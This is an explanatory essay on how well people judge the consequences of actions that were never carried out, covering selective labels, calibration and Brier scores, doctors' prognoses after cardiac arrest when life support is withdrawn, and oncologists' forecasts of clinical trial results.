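# How well people judge the consequences of actions that were never executed

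## What a judgement about an untried action is, and how it can be scored

People often decide whether an action should go ahead by predicting what it would do. A doctor predicts how a comatose patient would fare on continued life support, a judge predicts what a defendant would do if released, and an engineer reads a colleague's plan and predicts whether it would break anything. People can compare the prediction with the result only if the action goes ahead.

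Suppose a team wants to run a database migration, which moves a company's records from one storage system to another, on Saturday night. The engineer who has to sign it off estimates a one-in-three chance that it would corrupt customer orders, and refuses. On Monday the old database is working as it did on Friday. The refusal may have prevented corrupted orders or blocked a harmless improvement, and the old database would be working in either case. The engineer is an approver, the person or system that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. What the migration would have done to the orders is a counterfactual outcome, the result an action would have had if someone had taken it.

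### Three questions that sound alike

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: seeing, doing, and asking what would have happened had one acted differently. Three questions about a migration roughly match these levels: "Will the orders be intact on Monday?", "Would they be intact if we ran the migration?", and "Would they have been intact if we had run it?" Questions at a higher level can't be answered with only the information that suffices for a lower one.

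The answer to "Will they be intact?" depends on what actually happens, including whether the engineer refuses. A forecaster who knows nothing about databases can answer it well just by knowing that this engineer refuses almost everything.

The record of past migrations can give the wrong answer to the approver's question, "Would they be intact if we ran it?" Suppose 2% of the migrations that the company ran went wrong. Those migrations had all passed review, so the 2% is the failure rate among migrations that some engineer thought safe, and Saturday's may be different. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay by the blogger Dynomight on using betting markets to make decisions, illustrates the problem with vitamin D. People with high levels of the vitamin die at about half the rate of others, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the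 vitamin itself does little. The economist Robin Hanson describes how the problem affects decisions in his post *Decision Selection Bias*. An estimate of a company's value given that it dismisses its chief executive differs from an estimate of the dismissal's effect on that value, because whatever moves the board to act may also move the share price.

Someone answering "Would they have been intact had we run it?" can use evidence that arrived later. By Monday the engineer may know that the network went down at two on Sunday morning, which would have wrecked the migration halfway through. Friday's estimate of one in three could still have been the best available at the time. Scoring that estimate requires finding out what would have happened, which is the hard part.

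### Why only one outcome per case is ever seen

The standard account of the difficulty goes back to Donald Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974). Each case has one potential outcome for every action that someone could take on it. Holland, in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), writes these outcomes as Y<sub>t</sub>(u), the result for case u under the treatment, and Y<sub>c</sub>(u), the result without it. The effect of the treatment on that case is the difference between the two results. Only one of the results happens, so nobody can observe the difference. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

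The textbook chapter *Causality* by Imbens and Rubin gives the example of taking an aspirin for a headache that is gone an hour later. You can't tell from this whether the aspirin cured the headache or it would have gone anyway. Similarly, when a database migration runs and does no harm, you don't see what would have happened without it, and the old database might have crashed that night. If the migration is refused, the unseen outcome is the one the approver cares about most, which is what the migration would have done.

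Some cases look like exceptions. If you flick a switch and the light comes on, you seem to know both outcomes. Holland's reply is that you are assuming the room would otherwise have stayed dark, which is a fine assumption until the light has been flickering all evening. He describes two ways round the problem. A scientist can argue that two cases are alike enough for one to stand in for the other, as when an engineer rehearses the migration on a copy of the database. Or a statistician can give up on the single case and estimate an average. If some cases get the treatment and others do not, then

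$$T = E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$$

and different cases can supply the two terms on the right. Both routes rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

Imbens and Rubin give two warnings that apply to approvers. First, the same object at a later time counts as a different case, so a smooth migration in March is only indirect evidence about the Saturday in January. Second, the alternative to the action must be specified. They ask whether a woman who had not gone to college would have joined the army or an artists' colony. Similarly, refusing a migration can mean never moving the data, or moving it next month with a better backup. Until someone says which, the claim that "the plan is worse than not doing it" is neither definitely true nor definitely false.

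### What an approver's record leaves out

Suppose an approver reads 100 plans, approves 60 and rejects 40, and 6 of the approved plans fail. The observed failure rate is 10%.

If 4 of the 40 rejected plans would have failed, the same 10% rate as among the approved plans, then 10 of the 100 plans were bad. The approver stopped 4 of those 10 (40%) and 36 of the 90 good ones (also 40%), which is no better than drawing lots. If instead 20 of the 40 would have failed, then 26 plans were bad, and the approver showed real skill by stopping 20 of them (77%) and only 20 of the 74 good ones (27%). The record is the same in both cases, with 60 plans passed and 6 of those failing.

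Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Selective labels are data in which outcomes appear only for the cases that a decision-maker allowed to go ahead. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant skips the hearing only if the judge released him. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical statisticians had long worked on a closely related problem, verification bias. If only selected patients get the definitive test for a disease, estimates of how accurately doctors detect it can be wrong.

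When outcomes are recorded only for approved actions, the record can show that an approver was too lenient but hardly ever that one was too strict. Alexander D'Amour, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025). He once advised a company that wanted to know whether software could improve on its loan officers. It was easy to check the software when it would have refused a loan the officers had made, because repayment data existed, but there was no such data when it would have approved a loan they had refused.

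Without further assumptions, we can only set limits on how many of the missing cases would have failed. D'Amour, explaining results by the statistician Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, describes finding one limit by assuming that every refused case would have failed and the other by assuming that none would have. For the hundred plans, this puts the number of bad ones between 6 and 46. These limits are valid but very wide, and they widen as the approver refuses more. Refusing more can also make the visible record look better. An approver who passes only the twenty most routine plans may never have a failure, while any mistaken refusals hurt whoever proposed the other eighty. D'Amour sees the same split in lending, where defaults hurt the lender and mistaken refusals hurt the applicant.

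### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Even if every outcome were known, a set of predictions could be good in several ways. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it doesn't. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It is how often a randomly chosen case where the event happened was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen case where it didn't, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. If each rejection is treated as a prediction of failure, the approver in the last example scores 0.5 in the first version and 0.75 in the second.

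The Brier score mixes the two qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and what happened, y, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for rain forecasts. The original version, in his *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), counts "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern scale. Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. The squared difference meets this aim because, on average, a forecaster does best by stating the true probability.

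If an event happens in 40 of 100 cases, its base rate in that group is 40%. Someone who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Both give every case the same probability, so neither helps an approver choose between plans. Two other forecasters sort the cases into the same two piles, one of 40 cases in which the event happens 28 times and one of 60 in which it happens 12 times.

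| Answers given | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | no | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 40% every time | yes | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 70% for the first pile, 20% for the second | yes | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 100% for the first pile, 0% for the second | no | 0.75 | 0.24 |

The overconfident forecaster in the last row gets the same Brier score as the one who just repeats the base rate. The score alone therefore can't distinguish a forecaster who knows a lot about the cases but overstates it from one who knows only the average.

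Brier's own data show some of this. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained after 7% of those that gave a chance of rain below 20%, and after only half of those that gave a chance of 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their high numbers were much too high. That is the easier fault to correct, because a forecaster who learns of it can adjust the numbers.

Brier scores are also hard to compare between subjects, because they depend on how predictable the outcomes are. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that even someone who knows every true risk will on average score 0.25 on events with a true probability of 50%, and 0.09 on events with a true probability of 10%. Misjudging a probability by ten points adds only 0.01. In one of Hoessly's simulations, predictions biased upwards by ten points scored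 0.064 on fairly predictable outcomes, while perfect predictions scored 0.168 on less predictable ones. A doctor's Brier score therefore can't fairly be compared with a political forecaster's, but each can be compared with the score from always predicting the base rate in the same set of cases.

Whether discrimination or calibration matters more depends on how the approver uses the numbers. Picking the ten safest plans out of fifty takes only discrimination. A rule such as "refuse anything with more than a 5% chance of data loss" also needs calibration, particularly around 5%. Doctors deciding about life support need calibration too, but missing outcomes can make it hard to check. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,497 cardiac arrest patients, of whom 1,429 had no usable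 outcome because doctors limited treatment or another fatal complication came first. Nobody can compute calibration in the ordinary way for those patients, for whom a good prediction mattered most.

### Ways to recover a missing outcome

In a few settings, records exist of what would have happened if refused actions had been carried out, or someone can create them. Most of these settings yield averages, which don't establish anything certain about any single refusal.

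- In a randomised trial, chance decides which cases get the action. The cases that got it then show what would have happened, on average, to the ones that did not. The result covers only the kinds of case that people were willing to leave to chance.
- Sometimes cases reach decision-makers nearly at random, and some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Say a strict reviewer passes 60 plans in 100 and sees 6 fail, while a lenient one, with a similar hundred, passes 90 and sees 21 fail. The extra 30 plans brought 15 extra failures, so about half the plans in that middle band were bad. Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences of this kind to compare people with algorithms, and *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* draws on the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City. The sum works only if the lenient reviewer passes everything that the strict one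 would. D'Amour stresses that the data do not reveal how far two decision-makers' approvals overlap, since nobody sees both of them decide the same case.
- Places with different rules can stand in for one another. If one hospital continues a treatment that another stops, its patients give some idea of what the other hospital's patients lost or were spared. I would not lean on this without a close look at the patients, because hospitals differ in much else.
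- A simulation can go back to its starting point and run again with the refused action. This comes closest to showing both outcomes for a single case. The price is an assumption that the simulation behaves like the real thing, which is safer for a board game than for an economy.
- An organisation can carry out a random selection of proposals whatever its approvers think of them. Drawing ten of the 40 rejected plans by lot and running them would usually be enough to tell a failure rate of 10% from one of 50%, though not from one of 20%. Somebody has to be willing to run plans that a reviewer called dangerous, so this is more common with research ideas than with patients.

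When none of these is possible, researchers sometimes ask other experts what would have happened. Shen and colleagues have three to five such opinions for each patient whose outcome is missing, and they treat these opinions as beliefs. Agreement with a panel shows that a judgement is common among experts, but the experts may all be wrong in the same direction.

### Approving beforehand and judging afterwards

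Advance approval means letting an action go ahead only after a person has judged its expected consequences. Judging by results means rating the action once its consequences are known. Advance approval can prevent harm, but it relies on predictions, and when an action is refused, nobody finds out whether the prediction was wrong. Judging by results uses real outcomes, but the damage may already be done, and a single outcome is weak evidence of how good the choice was. If a migration with a 5% risk of failure fails, the engineer who approved it may still have been right to do so. People who know how something turned out also tend to misremember how foreseeable it was. The choice between the two methods comes up wherever a person supervises someone else's plans, and lately where an AI agent asks permission to run a command. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues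 that scoring decisions by their outcomes is defensible only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decider had the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

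## Doctors judging whether a patient would have recovered had treatment continued

When a person's heart stops, the brain goes without oxygen. Even if doctors restart the heart, the patient often stays in a coma on life support, and for some days nobody can tell how bad the brain damage is. Doctors test the patient's reflexes, scan the brain and record its electrical activity to judge whether the patient will wake up. If they think the patient won't, most families choose to stop treatment. According to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, withdrawal of life support is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest in the United States and happens to 40–80% of comatose survivors.

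When doctors refuse to continue life support, the patient dies as they predicted, which seems to confirm their judgment. An engineer who refuses a database migration gets no such apparent confirmation. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that people act on in a way that brings about the predicted outcome. They call it "transformative" if the patient would otherwise have recovered, and "operative" if the outcome would have been poor anyway. Nobody can tell from the death which it was. Doctors find out when a prognosis was too hopeful but not when it was too gloomy, so experience can make them more pessimistic without making them more accurate.

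Waiting longer also carries risks. Graham (2020), in *Burying our mistakes*, describes a "window of opportunity" soon after a severe brain injury, when the patient is unstable and stopping treatment leads to a quick death. If the family lets it pass and the patient survives with a disability they would have found unacceptable, the family may have to wait for the patient to develop a pneumonia that doctors can leave untreated. The same fear discourages doctors from testing a poor prognosis directly, because they would have to keep treating someone they expect to end up in that state. Researchers have therefore mostly used indirect methods.

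### Asking 38 experts about patients who had died

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to fill in the missing outcomes with expert opinion. It covers 2,391 comatose patients whom one centre in Pittsburgh treated between 2010 and 2022, excluding those who died because of an advance directive. Of these, 620 woke up and left hospital alive. Another 340 had a clearly poor outcome, with 246 brain dead and 94 still unresponsive when they left hospital.

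That left 1,431 patients, or 60%, whose outcome under full treatment is unknown. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because they expected a poor neurological recovery. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues included these 564 because doctors may have withheld treatments such as dialysis without recording the decision. The study's main figures therefore cover more than withdrawals of life support.

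The 38 experts came from several countries. Each had to meet two of three conditions: having cared for more than 150 such patients, having published more than three papers on the subject in three years, or having helped to lead a large trial. They met by video in groups of three or four, saw a summary of each case with the original scans and brain recordings, and could question a presenter who had the full medical record. Each expert then estimated alone the patient's "probability of regaining consciousness and surviving hospital discharge" if life-sustaining therapies had been continued. They chose from seven answers (0%, up to 1%, 1–5%, 5–10%, 10–25%, 25–50% and above 50%), each with a verbal label such as "trivial chance" or "moderate chance". The experts spent a total of 1,032 hours on the work and produced 4,381 estimates.

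In 64% of the cases, at least one expert saw a chance of recovery of 1% or more. Elmer and colleagues chose 1% because clinicians in an earlier survey had treated it as the level that matters. The picture changes a good deal at higher thresholds:

| Chance of recovery | No expert saw it | Some did | All did |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 518 (36%) | 686 (48%) | 227 (16%) |
| At least 5% | 988 (69%) | 373 (26%) | 70 (5%) |
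| At least 10% | 1,228 (86%) | 185 (13%) | 18 (1%) |

The 64% also depends on how many experts reviewed each case, since adding experts can raise but cannot lower the share of cases in which at least one is hopeful. The median estimate was below 1%, so the panel thought most of these patients had little or no chance of recovery. The experts disagreed about whether that chance was small or zero, a difference that can matter greatly to a family.

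In 19% of cases, the experts' highest and lowest estimates were at least three steps apart, which is the distance from "no chance" to 5–10%. One expert was below the group's median in 9 of 12 cases, and another was above it in 20 of 26. Yet their median confidence was "very certain" in both disputed and agreed cases, though fewer experts called themselves completely certain when they disagreed. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave slightly lower estimates than outsiders. The hospital's own experts may share the local habits of judgement that led to the withdrawals, or, as Elmer and colleagues suggest, the outsiders may have been less certain because they didn't know the hospital.

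In one of two checks, the researchers showed 34 cases to the same experts again at least a year later, without telling them the cases were repeats. The median change was zero steps. Individual experts are therefore consistent, and the spread comes from real differences between them.

They also included 30 patients who had recovered, and concealed this from the experts. The experts' median estimate of these patients' chance of recovery was above 50%, and the lowest estimate was 25–50%. This is good evidence of discrimination, but the test was probably easy, because the summaries ran up to hospital discharge and most patients who recovered had shown signs of recovery by then. The result is also weak evidence about calibration at low estimates, where the disputes were. To check that, doctors would have to continue treatment for hundreds of patients with estimates of 1–5%.

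In the 1,431 main cases, the experts knew that the patient had died, and this hindsight may have lowered their estimates. They had also trained in hospitals where withdrawing treatment can keep doctors from finding out that a prognosis was too pessimistic. Elmer and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They note that without the panel, one could say only that the share of good outcomes in the whole group lay between 26% and 86%.

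Other studies give little reason to trust doctors' confidence. *Experience in Rehabilitation Medicine Affects Prognosis and End-of-Life Decision-Making of Neurologists* reports a survey in which neurologists judged the same patient. Their ratings of the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and communicating ranged from 1 to 8 on a ten-point scale. Their confidence averaged 7.4, and those who gave lower ratings tended to be more confident. Steinberg, Callaway and colleagues (2020), in *Are providers overconfident in predicting outcome after cardiac arrest?*, collected 470 predictions about 62 real patients. The predictions were right about survival 66% of the time. Always predicting death would have been right for about 79% of the patients, since 49 of the 62 died. Confidence explained only 9% of the variation in accuracy.

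Steinberg and colleagues found that 90% of the wrong survival predictions were too optimistic. This does not rule out undue pessimism, because they counted death after withdrawal of life support as death. If a doctor predicted survival and the treating team then stopped life support on a patient who would have lived, the correct prediction was counted as an optimistic error.

### Comparing places that withdraw treatment with places that don't

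Doctors in South Korea and parts of Italy rarely withdraw life support, so researchers can see there what happens when treatment continues. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 497 patients whose treatment was stopped for neurological reasons more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest with 975 control patients from a Korean registry and 245 from an Italian study. The 497 came from two large trials that permitted withdrawal. A good outcome meant being independent in basic daily activities six months after the arrest.

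The two groups differ in many ways, so the researchers used propensity matching. A propensity score is the probability that a patient with certain recorded characteristics X would have treatment withdrawn:

$$e(x) = P(\text{withdrawal} \mid X = x)$$

Here the characteristics included age, sex, how long it took to restart the heart, whether anyone saw the collapse, and the results of neurological tests. The researchers paired each patient who had treatment withdrawn with a control who had nearly the same score. Across many pairs, the recorded characteristics should be similar in the two groups. If nothing else influenced both withdrawal and recovery, the remaining difference in outcomes is the effect of withdrawal. Matching can't rule out other such influences, such as a doctor's unrecorded impression at the bedside.

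The researchers also required both patients in each pair to have the same number of unfavourable signs from the 2021 European guidelines. These signs include missing pupil and corneal reflexes, a severely abnormal brain recording, and no response in the brain's cortex when a nerve in the arm is stimulated. The guidelines treat two or more signs as a basis for predicting a poor outcome.

Of the 497 patients, 303 had at least two signs. None of them recovered well, and neither did any of their matched controls, 133 in Korea and 69 in Italy. Including unmatched patients, 413 Korean and Italian patients had two or more signs and none recovered well, which is compatible with a true rate of good recovery of up to about 0.7%. Continued treatment improved survival. After six months, 15% of the matched Korean controls and 25% of the Italian ones were alive, all with severe disability.

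Lagebrant and colleagues report a good-outcome rate of 0.3% after withdrawal of treatment, against 18–26% among matched controls. According to the full results, these percentages cover all matched patients, although the abstract gives them for patients with at most one sign, whose prognosis the guidelines call indeterminate. About half of the matched patients had two or more signs, and none of those recovered well. Among controls with at most one sign, 55 of 148 Korean patients (37%) and 43 of 94 Italian patients (46%) therefore had a good outcome. If the matching is sound, doctors withdrew treatment from many indeterminate patients who would have recovered.

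These rates may be too high, because the matching variables do not include whether the control was still in a coma when doctors withdrew treatment from the other patient. Half of the withdrawals came later than 143 hours (about six days), while in the Pittsburgh data half of the patients who recovered had woken within 47 hours. Some controls may therefore have woken before the decision would have arisen. The results by timing are consistent with this. Patients who had treatment withdrawn late had been in a coma longest, yet their controls did better (23–30% good outcomes) than the controls of patients with earlier withdrawals (10–15%). Part of the reason may be that fewer of the late group had two unfavourable signs.

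Lagebrant and colleagues also matched all eligible patients across the cohorts, whether or not treatment was withdrawn, and found nearly the same share of good outcomes (31–32%) in each. This is weaker evidence against harm than it looks, because ordinary differences between countries and hospitals could easily hide an effect as small as the one they estimate. They estimate that 17–18% of the 497 patients would have recovered well without withdrawal, which is fewer than 90 of the 2,768 eligible trial patients, or about three percentage points.

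### Clear signs and the uncertain middle

These results suggest that doctors predict recovery reliably when explicit criteria are met but poorly in uncertain cases. A newer German study, *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026), allows a partial test. It followed 101 patients who were still in a coma without sedation three days after the arrest and whose life support continued for at least four weeks. A third had a good outcome after a year.

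| Unfavourable signs in the first week | Patients | Good outcome after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 24 (45%) |
| One | 18 | 5 (28%) |
| Two or more | 15 | 1 (7%) |

The one patient who recovered despite two signs had a very abnormal brain recording and missing reflexes in the first week, but both had cleared by the second. None of the 16 patients with two or more signs in the second week recovered well. With so few patients, the true rate of good recovery could still be as high as 17%, but the result agrees with those from the much larger Korean and Italian groups. The claim about explicit criteria is therefore well supported, provided that doctors wait and repeat the tests. In Pittsburgh, half of the withdrawals of treatment for neurological reasons came within 76 hours and a quarter within 37, although guidelines advise waiting at least 72 hours before making a prognosis.

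The criteria also identified fewer than a quarter of the German patients who did badly. The rest had the same number of signs as many patients who recovered. When two signs are present, the prediction is reliable mainly because it follows a rule that researchers have tested on patients whose treatment continued. Its reliability is therefore only weak evidence that doctors can foresee outcomes without such a rule.

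The evidence is harder to interpret for patients whose prognosis was uncertain. Among the German patients with one sign or none in the first week, 29 of 71 (41%) recovered well, close to the rates among the Korean and Italian controls. These patients were all in a coma on day three, so early waking can't explain the figure. But Goetze and colleagues had excluded 39 patients whose treatment doctors withdrew, and those patients looked much worse. Nearly half lacked the brain's response to nerve stimulation, compared with 7% of the patients who continued treatment and had a poor outcome. A statistical model built on the other patients gave 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data at least a 90% probability of a poor outcome. Goetze and colleagues think this suggests most of the withdrawals were not premature, though they accept that nobody can check the model on patients who died after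 withdrawal.

The Pittsburgh experts were far more pessimistic than the matched comparison. Even if every case gets the highest figure its most hopeful expert could have meant, and the 203 cases in which someone saw at least a 10% chance each get a generous 50%, the average chance of recovery is about 11%. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate 17–18%, using a stricter definition of recovery. This gap doesn't prove that the experts were too pessimistic, because the patients were different. In the trials, 62% of those who had treatment withdrawn had a heart rhythm that a defibrillator can correct, which is associated with better recovery, compared with 21% of the Pittsburgh group. An earlier analysis by Elmer's group, which Graham cites, also relied on comparisons with similar patients. It estimated that 26% of patients whose treatment was withdrawn within 72 hours would have survived, about two-thirds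 of them with a good recovery.

Doctors' judgements about indeterminate cases are therefore not worthless, but experts disagree with one another while feeling sure, and some patients almost certainly die who would have recovered had treatment continued. The number is unknown, with plausible estimates ranging from a few percent to more than a third of the indeterminate cases.

Graham proposes treating everyone aggressively at first when the prognosis is unclear, and being readier to withdraw treatment later, once it is clear that the patient will not recover to a level they would accept. The German data give this some support. A patient's first score on a standard test of behaviour in coma did not help predict the outcome, but the best score in the first two weeks did, and adding it to the other tests improved predictions, so waiting gave doctors information they did not have on day three.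 The drawback is that more people survive with severe disability, as in Korea and Italy, unless doctors and families actually stop treatment later.

### What the missing outcomes do to prediction models

Hospitals would like software to make these predictions, and developers train it on data from past patients. The simplest approach is to record everyone who died after treatment was withdrawn as a poor outcome. A model trained this way partly learns to predict when doctors withdrew treatment. Mertens and colleagues describe the same problem with new medical tests. If an established test wrongly indicates hopeless damage, doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies, then a new test that correctly indicated a chance of recovery is counted as wrong. Hiding the new test's results from the doctors doesn't prevent this, because they acted on the old test.

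In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) studied what happens when developers try to improve the labels, which are the recorded answers that a machine learning model learns to predict. Labels are indeterminate when some of the true answers are unknowable and every way of filling them in rests on unverifiable assumptions. Here, nobody saw whether the patients would have recovered had treatment continued, and the experts who estimated it disagree.

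The researchers built ten models using data from 2,676 patients, 1,650 of whom had no knowable outcome. The models differed only in how the researchers handled those 1,650 cases. They left the cases out of one model, treated every withdrawal as correct in another, and in a third gave each patient the outcome of the most similar patient whose treatment had continued. For several models, they used the estimates of the 38 experts, for instance by taking the average or the most hopeful one.

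The ten models performed almost equally well on patients with known outcomes, with AUROCs between 0.921 and 0.927, but their predictions often differed for patients with unknown outcomes. For 323 of these patients, about 20%, at least one model put the chance of recovery at 1% or less while another put it above 10%. One patient's chance was above 70% according to the model trained on the most hopeful expert's judgments, but below 5% according to the model based on similar patients. For another patient, the second of these models gave the higher estimate. The models also ranked patients differently, so raising or lowering all of one model's probabilities would not make them match another's.

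Developers usually test only on known outcomes, so they would find the ten models equally good and could pick any of them. Whether a patient near the 1% threshold lives or dies might then depend on that choice. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because they also wouldn't show whether patients taken off treatment would have recovered.

Shen and colleagues propose scoring a model separately on patients with known outcomes and patients with only expert guesses, and letting developers choose how much weight each group gets in training. This makes the choice of weights explicit but doesn't determine what they should be. Schoeffer and colleagues would prefer that the software predict something people can check, such as how experts judged similar patients in the past and how much they disagreed. If a doctor could see that specialists were split over similar patients, that may be a reason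 to wait a few more days before stopping treatment.

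## Cancer specialists predicting whether a treatment will work in a trial

Clinical trials avoid the self-fulfilling prophecies of intensive care. If a cancer specialist outside the trial predicts that a new drug will fail, the trial still goes ahead, and anyone can later compare the prediction with the result. Patients are assigned at random to the new drug or the usual treatment, so the result reflects the average effect of the drug itself.

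The expert predicts whether the trial will be positive, meaning that the new treatment does better on the trial's main measure (its primary endpoint) by more than chance would easily explain. A treatment that works can still have a negative trial, because researchers often make a trial just large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect they hope for. In such a trial, a drug that works exactly as well as hoped still fails one time in five.

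### What 137 oncologists predicted

In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (2021), Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 specialists in lung, colorectal and genitourinary cancer for the probability of a positive result in each of five ongoing trials in their own specialty. If everyone in a specialty saw the same five trials, the study covered fifteen, of which six (40%) were positive.

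| Forecasts | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers from 0% to 100% | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Individual oncologists, on average | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| The oncologists' forecasts pooled | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 40% every time | 0.24 | 0.5 |

The oncologists could have known roughly what constant answer to give, because *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* reports 118 positive results among 297 trials that tested whether a treatment was superior, which is also 40%. Benjamin and colleagues report that an algorithm trained on base rates did better still, at 0.19. Giving the same answer for every trial can't score below 0.24 when 40% of trials are positive, so the algorithm presumably used different rates for different kinds of trial.

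The individual oncologists did worse than a constant answer because their forecasts varied a lot without following the results. When forecasts are unrelated to outcomes, the expected Brier score is

$$BS = r(1-r) + (m-r)^2 + s^2$$

where r is the share of positive trials, m is the average forecast and s is the standard deviation of the forecasts, roughly their typical distance from that average. The first term is 0.24. The average forecast was 34%, so the second term is less than 0.004. Most of the remaining 0.05 must come from the third, which means that a typical forecast was about 20 percentage points away from the average. Pooling cancels much of this variation. That explains why the pooled score was better even though the pool was no better at telling the successes from the failures.

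The average forecast was slightly pessimistic, but the six-point gap means little because one fewer success among the fifteen trials would have lowered the actual rate to 33%.

The small number of trials also weakens the finding about discrimination. The oncologists made several hundred forecasts, but these covered only fifteen results. With six successes and nine failures, someone ranking the trials at random could easily get an AUROC anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. A group with moderate skill could therefore have scored 0.43 with some bad luck. Jonathan Kimmelman, an ethicist at McGill University who worked on the study, also expressed reservations in an interview with The ASCO Post, *Ethical Considerations Before Launching a Clinical Cancer Trial*. He said that better incentives might have changed the results, and that his group was writing up another study in which oncologists had shown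 "surprisingly high skill".

### Feedback on five trials

A later study from the same group did find some skill. Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, tested whether feedback improves forecasts. They randomly assigned 148 experts in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma to two groups. One group first predicted the results of five recently completed trials and learned how accurate they had been. Together, the two groups then made 1,217 forecasts about 25 ongoing trials.

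The average Brier score was 0.22 without feedback and 0.21 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AUROC was 0.70 without feedback and 0.73 with it, and calibration was the same in both groups.

An expert can't learn much from five results. Suppose an expert gives each of five trials a 60% chance of success when the true chance is 40%. The expert expects three successes, but on average there will be two. Even if 60% were correct, two or fewer trials would succeed about a third of the time, so the expert can't tell a bias of twenty points from bad luck. These experts were also fairly well calibrated, which left little to correct. To get better at telling which trials would succeed, they would have had to learn which features of a drug or a trial are associated with success, and five examples hardly help with that.

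The training was brief, so the study is good evidence that a short session does little but weak evidence about longer training. More practice on real trials would also be slow, because experts would have to wait years for results or work through many old trials whose results they did not already know.

A score of 0.22 is better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%, but if a third of the trials had been positive, always predicting one in three would also have scored 0.22. The AUROC of about 0.7 is better evidence of skill, since any constant prediction would give 0.5. It's unclear why these experts did so much better than those in the first study. Trials in breast and blood cancers may be easier to predict, or the first group may have been unlucky with its fifteen trials.

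People who run a trial know more about it than outside experts, but they are also more hopeful. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked lead researchers to forecast their own trials, most of them outside cancer. Of the 104 trials with a known main result, 43% were positive, while the average forecast was 60%. The forecasts ranked the trials fairly well (AUROC 0.76), but their Brier score was a poor 0.25, largely because of poor calibration. Adjusting the probabilities to match the observed frequencies would have lowered the score to about 0.19. A reviewer who hears "80%" from the person proposing a trial should therefore lower the number but not ignore it. Only 17% of the researchers approached replied, and their trials were so varied that ranking them may have been easier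 than ranking five trials in one kind of cancer.

Cancer researchers also tend to plan for larger effects than they find. In *Optimism Bias in Contemporary National Clinical Trial Network Phase 3 Trials*, Zakeri, Noticewala and colleagues examined 108 large trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute, of which 22% favoured the new treatment. At the median ratio of observed to planned results, researchers who planned for a 30% reduction in the rate of deaths or relapses would have found a reduction of about 12%. In 77% of the trials, the protocol included no reason for the size of the assumed effect. Optimism may not be the only cause, because assuming a large effect also lets researchers run a smaller, cheaper trial.

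### Predicting a course and predicting an effect

An oncologist estimating how long a patient will live predicts the course of the disease under the treatment the patient will actually get. To predict a trial's result, they have to judge how the course would differ between the trial treatment and the control. Oncologists see how their patients fare every week, but they can never observe that difference in a single patient.

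Doctors are reasonably good at predicting whether cancer patients will survive the next few months. In *How accurate is clinical prognostication by oncologists during routine practice* (Kupf, Thanner and colleagues, 2024), 18 doctors at a German hospital judged whether 736 cancer patients would survive the six months after leaving hospital, and they were right 77% of the time. But someone who always predicted survival would have been right at least about 65% of the time, because that share of the judgements concerned patients who lived more than nine months.

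The probabilities the specialists gave in the last month of the study are more informative. About half of the patients given a 50% chance survived, and all 80 answers of 0% or 100% were right. Kupf and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.193, but their reported hit rates imply a score of at most about 0.18 on the modern scale. They may have used Brier's original version, in which case the modern figure would be about 0.10.

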